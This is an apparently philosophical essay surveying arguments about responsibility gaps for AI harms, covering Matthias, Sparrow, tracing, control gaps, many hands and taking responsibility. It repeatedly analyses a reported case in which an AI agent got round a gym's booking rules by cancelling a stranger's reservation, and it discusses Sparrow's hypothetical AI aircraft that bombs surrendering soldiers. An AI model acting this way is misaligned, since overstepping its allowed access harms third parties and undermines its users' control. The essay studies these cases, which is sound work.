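Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for *selling* such elevators without properly warning of the dangers in the manual. He calls this "a different point", and strictly speaking he is right, since blame for selling a product without a proper warning differs from blame for a particular delay. But his argument therefore never cleared manufacturers of all blame, and people who hold developers responsible for the risks they create begin with a similar idea.

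The concession also shrinks the gap. It leaves only cases where the maker designed the machine sensibly and gave fair warning, and the user took care, but the machine still caused harm. These cases look much like the sandstorm on Mars, where Matthias accepts that nobody was at fault.

His fifth premise is that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can check, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. If so, it is hard to blame a manufacturer for choosing a learning system, since there may have been no safer option.

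This is fairly convincing for sixteen elevators serving ninety floors. It is much less convincing for the robot pet, or for the AI agent in Australia, whose user could have joined the waiting list himself. Even if society needs learning machines in general, it doesn't follow that a company has to release a particular one this month with access to other people's accounts. The company could wait or restrict the access.

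### Whether today's models learn in use

The third premise fits machines that keep learning after they are sold. The leading language models mostly don't, at least not by changing their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, explains that a frontier model's weights stay fixed after deployment. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, the software has saved notes from earlier conversations in a separate database and can add them to the model's input.

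One reason for keeping the weights fixed is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned before. Another is that malicious users could teach a model to be racist. Researchers are working on alternatives such as Google's Titans design, which adds a small memory module whose weights change during use while the main model stays fixed. But in late November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, still referred to "the basic learning capabilities that these models lack" (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

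Cursor, which makes software for programmers, is a partial exception. It retrains its coding model Composer on what users do with it and can produce a new version about every five hours. Composer differs from the elevator because the company collects the data, runs the training and releases each version, so it has a chance to test each one before release. The company also chooses whether to release versions faster than it can test them.

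Fixed weights weaken Matthias's argument. In his elevator example, the part that keeps changing is also the part that nobody can read. In a typical chatbot or AI agent, these are different parts. Nobody can fully read the weights, but they stay as they were when the developer tested them. The context changes as the agent opens web pages and saves notes, but much of it is ordinary text that a person can inspect and delete. A developer can therefore test the same network that will later act, which Matthias's elevator manufacturer could not do.

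The developer may still be unable to predict what the agent will do. Nobody can test a network on every web page and every set of notes it might meet, and an agent can act much faster than anyone can read its records. The agent in Australia found the flaw in the gym's booking system during the task, with no reported change to Claude's weights, and no manual could have listed that discovery in advance. One can therefore restate the third premise, without mentioning learning in use, as the claim that makers and operators can't predict particular actions because the network is opaque and the situations are new. But this makes the machine less special. A company that sends a new employee to deal with strangers can't predict every conversation either, and people don't usually conclude that the company has no responsibility for what happens.

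### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that the machine can't be responsible either, a point Matthias does not argue. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Its reasons are perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing will frighten onlookers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it, and rules out three candidates.

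The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have told the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who use it anyway take on the responsibility. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

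The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon may be responsible in the same way if "autonomous" means only that the weapon's actions aren't always predictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, he argues, it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for the resulting deaths, because the officer didn't control the choice.

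The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that to be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. It must then at least be conceivable to punish whoever is responsible. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give its sensors electric shocks or destroy it, but in his view none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet these conditions.

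He concludes that armies should not use this weapon, because no one can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's practical conclusion. He argues that waging war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, both out of respect for the enemy and because grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why.

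Sparrow's argument works only if a machine can have enough autonomy to relieve the officer of responsibility but too little to be responsible itself. He thinks child soldiers show that this is possible. They make decisions their commanders don't control, but they don't understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to deserve punishment.

The comparison with child soldiers is apt, but it does little to excuse the commander. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children and using them to fight. The charge didn't require that he had ordered each thing they did, so someone can be to blame for putting a dangerous agent into battle even without controlling its choices. Sparrow could reply that this blame doesn't extend to the individual deaths, for which he thinks the victims' relatives are owed an answer.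 But a commander who sent the children could surely be made to give that answer.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer machines than Matthias's, which applies whenever people can't predict or control what a machine does. Sparrow holds that the officer remains responsible for an unpredictable machine unless it makes choices of its own. Current language models respond to reasons only partly and unreliably, so it is debatable whether they make such choices. If they don't, Sparrow's artillery comparison suggests that whoever deploys them stays responsible.

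The claim about punishment is also open to doubt. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and replies to it. People blame and fine companies, which feel nothing, although Sparrow could say that the blame really falls on the people who run them. Semler's case for moral agency without consciousness raises a deeper difficulty. If a being without feelings could understand that it was wrong to bomb the soldiers and do it anyway, it would seem to deserve blame, even if nothing we did to it could count as punishment. Sparrow's argument is stronger for present machines, which probably lack that understanding too.

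### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both ask who is to blame after something goes wrong. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that leaving no one to blame is only one of the ways AI can disturb responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | a person who deserves blame | an avoidable crash involving an automated car, which nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
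| Moral accountability | people's ability to explain their decisions to each other | a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with an AI system |
| Public accountability | public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | a benefits office that relies on a private contractor's software and can't account for its mistakes |
| Active responsibility | awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, or the ability or will to fulfil it | a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's harmful effects are not her concern |

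These gaps also have causes other than learning. In the car example, the driver depends on a manufacturer, which uses software from a second company and a machine learning model from a third, trained partly on data from other drivers. Public agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. A crash may result from small contributions by all of them, none blameworthy on its own. Political theorists called this the "problem of many hands" long before it came up in discussions of AI, and it can arise in a bureaucracy with no learning machines. The benefits office may be unable to explain a decision simply because the contractor keeps its software secret.

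Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, doubt that such distinctions help. They say that when a machine has done harm, people first want to know whom they can blame, and further distinctions may only add confusion. This fairly describes what people want after a crash, but the patient is owed an explanation even if the diagnosis is correct and there is no one to blame.

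In a culpability gap nobody is blameworthy, but in the other three gaps someone usually still has a duty and is failing to meet it. The doctor remains answerable because the patient can rightly ask her for reasons, even though she has no good answer to give. The manager who believes that harm is not her concern still has a duty to prevent it, and she may be to blame for holding that belief. Only the culpability gap, then, could leave no one responsible in the sense that Matthias had in mind. The other three are reasons to change how people work with AI, and often grounds for holding particular people to account.

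### Promises that nobody made

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots produce a further kind of responsibility gap, even when they do no serious harm. It concerns speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. These create obligations to particular people. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, your obligation to be right is to that friend, not to the public at large. If you promise to mow a neighbour's lawn, your obligation is to that neighbour, who can complain if you don't.

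Löhr imagines a future assistant called Alexa 2.0, which tells a user that a film starts at 8 pm. The user turns up and finds that 8 pm was the start time in Hong Kong. When he complains, the assistant promises to be more careful. Someone should owe this user the truth about the film, and someone should be bound by the promise, but it is hard to say who, because the chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anything.

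Several philosophers answer that the chatbot is a proxy and the real speaker is the company or its engineers. Löhr agrees for simple purchases. If a user orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But he thinks the account fails for most of what a sophisticated chatbot says. If the assistant fails to turn on the oven and dinner is cold, Amazon can reply that the product isn't defective and is still learning its owner's habits. He concludes that we must either extend responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really make assertions and promises, which would leave us without words for what they do. He prefers the first option.

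Amazon's excuse depends on the assistant learning in use, so "it is still learning" is a poor excuse if its network doesn't change. Löhr says existing apps adapt by adjusting their networks to the user, but most leading models adapt through stored notes, as Transformer explains. A model with fixed weights that confuses time zones today will remain prone to the same mistake until the company retrains it, unless a saved note happens to prevent it.

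Löhr's other option is also less mysterious than he suggests. People rely on a thermometer without supposing that it asserts anything, and they complain to the shop if it is wrong. A user could treat a chatbot's statement about the film the same way, as information from a product whose maker is answerable for its reliability. This view leaves out that the user may feel someone told him the film started at eight, although nobody at the company did. But it does allow him to take his complaint to the maker.

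Promises are harder to treat this way because they aren't information. When a chatbot with fixed weights and no stored notes promises to be more careful next time, nothing about it will have changed by then. Holding the chatbot responsible as well would not help the user, who could get only another apology and another empty promise. The people who can make the chatbot more careful, or stop it from promising to be, work for the company that trained it.

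## The argument that people remain responsible for the risks they create

A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day can't steer the fire once it spreads, but he chose to light it and chose the day. If the fire burns down a neighbour's barn, people blame him for those choices. Many philosophers answer Matthias in the same way. A developer may be unable to predict or control what a trained system does on a particular occasion, but she still controls whether to build it, how thoroughly to test it, what access to give it and whether to release it.

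This argument can't make developers blameworthy for everything that follows. The farmer might have chosen a still, damp day and been surprised by a freak gust. So the argument needs an account of when an earlier choice was bad enough to make someone blameworthy for a later harm. It also has to account for the many people who help to build and run a modern AI system, each of whom makes only some of the choices.

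### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

People blame a drunk driver for a crash because he chose to drink when he was going to drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) extends this reasoning to AI through the case of a driver with epilepsy. She knows that she might have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. On this view she is responsible even though she had lost control of the car, because she knew the risk and was able to weigh it against her wish to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon that kills civilians is also responsible, because he knew what kind of mistake it might make, even though he couldn't know when or where.

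Philosophers call a kind of event a type and a particular occurrence of it a token. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevators could not have foreseen the token, one executive's half-hour wait on one day, but tracing requires only that people could have foreseen the type. For example, a surgeon who operates drunk doesn't need to know which artery she will cut to be responsible for cutting it.

Foreseeing a type of harm can't be enough for blame. All drivers know that drivers sometimes kill cyclists, and if that knowledge were enough, they would be to blame for any accident however carefully they drove. The view that people who take a risk are responsible for what comes of it may be right about answerability, but it is too strong for blame. The earlier choice to take a risk is blameworthy if the risk was too large or the person did too little to reduce it. For example, it is reckless to drive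 a week after a seizure, but not after ten years without one and with a doctor's clearance.

A developer who didn't know how large a risk was is excused only if she wasn't to blame for not knowing. A driver who runs a red light can't plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Suppose a company releases a medical chatbot after testing it only on questions about adults, and the chatbot recommends an adult dose for a small child. A few dozen questions about children would have revealed the problem, so the company is to blame for not knowing about it. Suppose instead that the company tested thousands of such questions, and the mistake occurs only when a parent misspells the drug's name in one particular way. Then its ignorance is much closer to blameless, like that of a nurse who trusts a mislabelled vial.

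Unlike the nurse, who had no reason to suspect the label, a developer knows that she can't read what a network has learned. That gives her a reason to test more and grant less access.

An engineer who skipped the tests may never have thought of them. If she never knowingly took a risk, it is hard to trace her ignorance to an earlier choice that would make it culpable. Some philosophers therefore deny that merely negligent people are blameworthy. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, points out that even if they are right, her excuse doesn't depend on the machine's autonomy, because she would be just as blameless if she had forgotten to check the brakes on an ordinary car.

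### Either an accident or someone's fault

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, turn this argument into a dilemma for anyone who believes in responsibility gaps. If a machine causes harm and no one did anything blameworthy, the harm was an accident and there is no responsibility gap. If blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

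Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) develop the argument in a later paper, *Artificial agents*. They think people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "someone must be to blame". A person may have a justification, as when she breaks a promise to help a friend move because her mother needs urgent care. She may have an excuse, such as dizziness or coercion. A small child is exempt from blame.

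People also overlook indirect blame, because it can fall on someone who was nowhere near the accident. If you sabotage a man's car, you may be to blame for the crash even though he was driving. The people who design, make and regulate a machine can similarly be to blame for what it does. This answers the worry that companies will use machines to avoid responsibility, since anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is to blame for doing so.

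Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it can be done. It must therefore be possible to attribute blame whenever it is fitting, so there can be no responsibility gap.

The argument is valid, but someone who believes in responsibility gaps can avoid it by not claiming that blame is fitting. She can say instead that a human who did what the machine did would have been to blame, but that nobody actually is. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is better compared to a small child than to a human adult. Nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a toddler breaks a vase.

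The comparison with a toddler who breaks a vase is less reassuring than it is meant to be. If the parents took reasonable care, people put the breakage down to bad luck, partly because every adult has to be a toddler first. Most AI products are optional, and someone usually profits from putting them where they can do harm, so a company needs a stronger defence than a parent does when it calls a harm an accident. The dilemma is sound as far as it goes, but a great deal depends on how much risk counts as acceptable, because a lenient enough standard would make almost every harm an accident.

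### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to discuss what they call control gaps rather than missing blame. A machine has a control gap when its actual control over events falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, which makes it riskier than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has a control gap even before he hits anyone, whereas a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not have one, however serious the crash.

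People can be at fault for a control gap before any harm occurs. A booking agent that would cancel a stranger's place in one run out of ten has the same control gap in the other nine. The people who build and regulate such a machine have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control. If they neglect it, they are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any resulting harm.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this would permit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this because the standard for machines may be stricter. We forgive human drivers their slow reactions because training can't entirely eliminate them, but we have no reason to forgive a similar flaw in a machine if engineers could fix it. This answers the objection but doesn't specify how strict a standard engineers must meet.

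There are four ways to close a control gap:

- turn the machine into a moral agent;
- give the people who work with it meaningful control over it;
- add safety barriers, such as a hard limit on what it can spend, or backups in case it destroys something;
- restrict where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Nobody currently knows how to do the first. The second, meaningful human control, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to follow the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned, and to behave differently when those reasons or the facts change. It resembles Fischer and Ravizza's reasons-responsiveness but applies to people and machine together. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved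 in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that she is responsible for its effects.

An automatic insulin pump meets the tracking condition if the dose follows the patient's needs, including on a day when she eats nothing. It meets the tracing condition if some doctor or engineer understands how the pump can fail and accepts that preventing this is her job. Both conditions can be met while nobody is watching the pump. By contrast, an official who has to approve or reject 200 computer recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to find out which ones she should reject.

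The tracing condition requires someone who understood the system, whereas blame can also trace back to an executive who should have understood it but never did. A system that fails this condition has a control gap, but people may still be to blame for what it does. Language models also have trouble with tracking, since a paraphrase can change their verdicts even when the reasons stay the same.

### Whether a responsibility gap would be bad

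Suppose responsibility gaps do sometimes occur. Königs challenges those who worry about them to say when they occur and why they would be bad.

To show when responsibility gaps could occur, Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. She can't control or predict what it does, and it injures bystanders. Its autonomy plainly doesn't excuse her. If gaps exist, then, they occur only when everyone took due care and nobody meant any harm. Königs notes that several other philosophers have made this point, including Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who deny that gaps occur at all. Daniel Tigard also denies that they occur. According to *Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024), his reason is that responsibility is richer and more dynamic than the gap argument assumes.

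The common worry about responsibility gaps is that people will stop taking care if no one can blame them. Königs replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so others can still blame them, make them pay compensation or punish them. This is persuasive as long as outsiders can tell who was careless, which is difficult if a company keeps its tests secret.

Königs is less convincing about Sparrow's claim that armies owe it to their enemies that someone be responsible for killing them. He says that armies can show respect in other ways, such as building a monument or observing a minute of silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to do everything possible not to kill them. He is surely right that saving a life matters more than expressing respect. But for a family to find out why their daughter died, somebody has to be answerable, and a monument doesn't meet that need.

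Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Königs had anticipated this objection and wrote that if a gap is a problem by definition, he would simply say there are no gaps. Champagne says he would count that as progress, but renaming the situation doesn't make it any better or worse.

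Champagne's other, more serious objection is that Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit the harm their machines will do, but nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous agent will decide. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that can fly wherever they like. Champagne asks whether we would be justified in holding a police officer responsible for firing it if the bullets chose to go elsewhere.

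An officer who fired a gun in a crowded street, knowing that its bullets choose their own direction, would perhaps not be responsible for the direction but would still have a lot to answer for. Champagne partly accepts this. He says that people can refrain from releasing autonomous robots and can demand answerability from anyone who releases them. The objection also applies only to machines with something like free will, whose decisions no longer depend on what their makers did. A current language model's dispositions come from its training, and its developer can test for many of them.

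### The fitness class, party by party

In the Australian case, the user had set up the agent himself, so he was also its deployer. When he asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, he already knew it could get past the gym's booking rules. He may not have guessed that it would remove a stranger, but he worked for a company that sells AI products and had good reason to ask how the agent would move him up.

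He could have told the agent to change nothing without his approval, or stopped when he learned that it could break the rules. No published account mentions him doing either. He was somewhat careless, and since all anyone lost was a place on a waiting list, he deserves mild blame. If the agent had removed someone the first time he asked for a booking, before he had any warning, there would be little to blame him for.

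OpenClaw's developers could have made the software ask for confirmation before doing anything that affected other people or that it couldn't undo. The public doesn't know whether they offered such a setting and the user ignored it or switched it off. The answer would considerably affect how the developers and the user share the blame.

Anthropic, which developed Claude, knew nothing about this gym. But the ASD classes the incident as specification gaming, a type of failure that developers can test for. Anthropic could have trained the model to leave other people's bookings alone or to ask first. Whether the company is to blame depends on how often its tests showed such behaviour and how it responded. If the model often took such shortcuts and Anthropic released it anyway, the removal is a consequence of that decision. If the model took them very rarely despite Anthropic's serious efforts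 to prevent them, the company may owe only an explanation and an improvement.

Finally, according to the agent, the booking system didn't check who was authorised to cancel a reservation. If that is correct, the system had an ordinary security flaw that someone with little technical skill could have exploited without AI, and its maker has perhaps the weakest excuse of anyone involved.

At least two parties probably did something wrong, and whether the others did too depends on facts that somebody knows. The case therefore doesn't seem to be a responsibility gap.

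### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks this is typical and that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, in the sense of answerability, where others see a gap. For him, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have done anything wrong. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck alone. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if it is short.

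In a similar case involving AI, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. On a foggy day the car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both people must answer for the whole crash, because adding more people need not reduce anyone's responsibility.

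The difficulty is then practical, because an AI system may have hundreds of contributors and nobody can question them all. Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few, but this seems too pessimistic. He accepts that some people have stronger obligations to answer than others, and it isn't arbitrary to start with those who had the most control and knew the most. An inquiry into Carol's software can reasonably question her before it questions the person who translated the manual.

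Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could accept all this and still say that blame is missing. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for harms, it is unclear why we would need blame when their answers revealed no fault. This is a good reply in the lorry driver's case, but it is harder to accept when a large company causes serious harm through many small lapses, none of which seems to deserve much blame.

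### When every contribution is small

Harms are hardest to trace to earlier choices when several people contributed to them. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium, and nearly 200 people died. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, the ship was unstable, and its designers had fitted no warning lights for the captain. Several people were at fault, and it is hard to work out how much each was to blame.

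Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone met a reasonable standard. Suppose an AI product has 20 components from 20 suppliers, and each component has an independent 0.1% chance per year of failing in a way that hurts someone. The chance that at least one fails this way in a year is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If the acceptable risk is 0.1% for a component and 1% for the product, every supplier has met its standard, but the product has about twice the acceptable risk.

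In that example, the fault lies with whoever put the components together without adding up the risks. If adding them up was nobody's job, the managers or regulators who failed to make it someone's job may be to blame. Sometimes nobody could reasonably have known that the risks would combine, but then the harm starts to look like an accident again.

A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The strike involved many contributors and remains disputed. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir makes Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system that US forces used in the war. The company says there is no evidence that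 its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

If the press reports are right, there are people to ask about each failure: those who should have updated the intelligence, those who received the warnings, and those who decided how far to rely on the software. The public doesn't yet know who was responsible, but people can be responsible for a failure even if they are never identified.

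### What the formal results show

Mathematical models can show more exactly when shared decisions leave no one responsible. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count someone as responsible for a harm only if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. They imagine two factories, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, beside a river where 15 kg will kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its pollutant, so factory B can no longer save the fish. But A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own 20 kg, so neither factory is responsible by this test.

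Yet A is responsible for the fact that neither is responsible for killing the fish. If A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it had killed them instead. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that when people act one after another, each acting once and knowing the earlier choices, someone is always responsible at some level if the harm was avoidable. This bears on a common excuse for releasing a risky AI system, that a competitor would have released one anyway. Even if that is true, a company that goes first makes it impossible for the competitor to prevent the harm by holding back.

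Voting can produce a similar puzzle. Suppose three managers may release a model only if it meets three safety requirements, and each manager thinks it fails a different one. If they vote on each requirement separately, each is judged met by two votes to one, and the model is released although all three managers think it shouldn't be. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that no individual is responsible for such a result, since everyone voted honestly. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that each could have voted strategically to prevent it. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, identify classes of voting procedure in which such gaps can't arise. The managers could also have noticed that they all opposed the release and voted on it directly.

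Braham and van Hees prove a more general result. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is capable of responsible action, her choice helped to cause that feature, and another choice would have been less likely to cause it. Suppose a hiring committee is choosing among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chairman breaks a tie by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation, because people who produced one outcome together are responsible for different features of it.

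They ask whether a way of making decisions could always have two properties:

- completeness, meaning that for every feature of the outcome, at least one person is responsible;
- uniformity, meaning that everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.

According to the theorem, only a dictatorship can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmentation. A dictator here is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to gaps.

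The proof assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes and a finite number of choices, and that everyone is capable of responsible action, understands the situation and has reasonable alternatives. It also assumes that the choice most likely to help cause something is the one least likely to help cause its absence. Every feature of an outcome is assumed to count, even one as trivial as the new employee's baldness, although the proof doesn't use all of them. The theorem shows only that a gap or fragmentation will occur in some possible run of the procedure, so it may be rare in practice.

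None of this shows that AI creates responsibility gaps. The fitness-class case suggests that responsibility will be fragmented, with the user answering for the request, Anthropic for the model's readiness to take shortcuts, and the booking system's maker for the missing check. The theorem also suggests that a company can't prevent this fragmentation by naming one "responsible person" unless she has the power to determine what happens. The theorem's model doesn't apply directly to AI, because it contains only responsible people and a fixed rule that turns their choices into an outcome, and an unpredictable machine that isn't responsible is neither of these.

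Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) do include such machines in *The Accountability Horizon*. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome: the participants' shares must add up to the whole, each share must be based on a causal contribution, no share may exceed what that participant could predict, and at least one share must be more than trivial. They prove that these requirements conflict if the AI agents are independent enough of human beliefs and approval, and if humans and agents influence each other in a loop. Roughly, if three participants could each predict only a quarter of what happened, their shares add up to at most three quarters, leaving at least a quarter of the responsibility unassigned.

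This makes Matthias's argument precise but adds little support, because the limit on each share is close to his own premise that responsibility requires prediction. Someone who accepts tracing will say the limit should depend on the types of harm a developer could have foreseen when she released the system. Kiener would reject the idea that responsibility comes in shares that must add up to a whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that highly autonomous systems need forms of collective accountability, and they don't claim that nobody could be accountable.

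### Whether AI adds anything new

Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to older problems about group responsibility. If an AI system is a moral agent that can be responsible, we should think of it as part of a collective agent, which can be responsible as a whole in the way that some philosophers think a company can. If the system can't be responsible, only the people who made and used it can be, and dividing responsibility among them is the familiar problem of many hands.

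Present systems probably can't be responsible, so the relevant half of this argument is the problem of many hands. It fits most real cases well, but not all conceivable ones. Königs stipulated that his engineer designed, built and operated the vehicle by herself, precisely to exclude that problem. If she had taken every reasonable precaution and the vehicle had still injured someone, no one would have been to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call that an accident. They may be right, but many hands wouldn't be the reason no one was to blame.

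Llorca Albareda does think that AI gives people new things to be responsible for, namely the huge collections of data and the criteria used in training, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies. If a popular model is disposed to cancel strangers' bookings, that disposition can show up in every agent that runs on it. Each user then contributes to one or two cancellations, each of which may be too minor to blame anyone for, but the developer has contributed to all of them.

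## Taking or assigning responsibility when no one is at fault

In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver hits a child who runs into the road too late for anyone to stop. The driver is sober, alert and well trained, but he will still feel something that a passenger in the lorry won't, however upset the passenger is. Williams called this agent-regret, the regret people feel about a bad outcome because they themselves brought it about, usually with a wish to make up for it. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and went back to work.

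Some of what the driver feels may be a suspicion that he was at fault, since he can't rule out that he would have stopped in time if he had looked up a moment earlier. If an inquiry proved that nobody could have stopped in time, that suspicion should fade, but some of the feeling would probably remain. A developer who took every reasonable precaution and whose system still hurt someone is in a similar position. It is an open question whether such a person owes the victim anything or merely has an understandable feeling.

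### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that developers do owe something, starting with an example from family life. A child at dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents may have done nothing wrong, yet everyone expects them to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. People expect something similar of a dog's owner when the dog bites a passer-by, and of an employee whose company has polluted a river.

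Goetze calls the connection in these cases moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins, and it gives the first person reason to take on some of the duties of someone at fault. Developers are entangled with their systems because their training choices carry their purposes into whatever the system does. They are also usually best placed to foresee and correct harm. If an autonomous drone mistakes a village for an enemy compound and kills a girl, the people who built, bought and launched it owe her family an apology, an explanation and, where possible, compensation. The engineers should also change the system, or perhaps give up military work.

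The account explains credit as well as responsibility for harm. The owner of a dog that rescues a stranger gets some of the praise, though she didn't order the rescue. A company that accepts credit for its system's discovery can't easily deny all responsibility for the system's mistakes.

Goetze is less convincing on how strong these duties are. Goetze argues that they grow with how important the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. But then an engineer whose work is central to her identity would owe a victim more than a colleague who did the same work for the salary, and the victim has no reason to accept that. A better measure would be how much each of them contributed and what each can do now. Uncertainty also doesn't seem to be the source of the duty, since the lorry driver should still speak to the parents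 after an inquiry has established exactly what he could and couldn't have done.

### Taking responsibility by declaring it

A victim can't wait for everyone entangled with an AI system to work out what they owe, but one of those people could perhaps settle the matter by taking responsibility. People often change obligations by speaking. Saying "I promise" creates a duty, and saying "go ahead" can remove one. Philosophers call these abilities normative powers, and Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be another, one that earlier writers had neglected.

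Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system has harmed someone and that nobody is responsible. A person can then take responsibility by communicating that she is doing so, which in an informal setting might just mean apologising. She can do this before or after the harm, but she must have been involved in developing or using the system. If a stranger did it, the victim might reasonably feel insulted or suspect an attempt to distract from those who were involved. Among those involved, taking responsibility is worth more from someone closer to the harm in time and place, and from someone whose contribution mattered more.

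The declaration makes her answerable, so she has a duty to explain what happened and, depending on the case, to apologise, find out how the victim is doing and take steps to prevent it from happening again. It doesn't make her blameworthy, because blame requires fault and a declaration can't create fault.

Kiener models the argument on David Owens's account of promising. Owens holds that promises matter partly because they give the recipient authority over what someone else must do, including the authority to release that person from the obligation. In Kiener's view, people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. They want an explanation, but they also want to be entitled to one, so that others don't treat their injury as just bad luck or an insurance matter.

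One might object that the declaration is superfluous, because an engineer who can easily give a victim a badly needed explanation ought to do so anyway. Kiener replies that a general duty to help gives this victim no claim on this engineer, and can't make an apology fitting, because an apology admits responsibility. The first half of the reply is persuasive. Unlike an engineer who explains things out of kindness, one who has taken responsibility isn't entitled to stop when the phone calls become tiresome.

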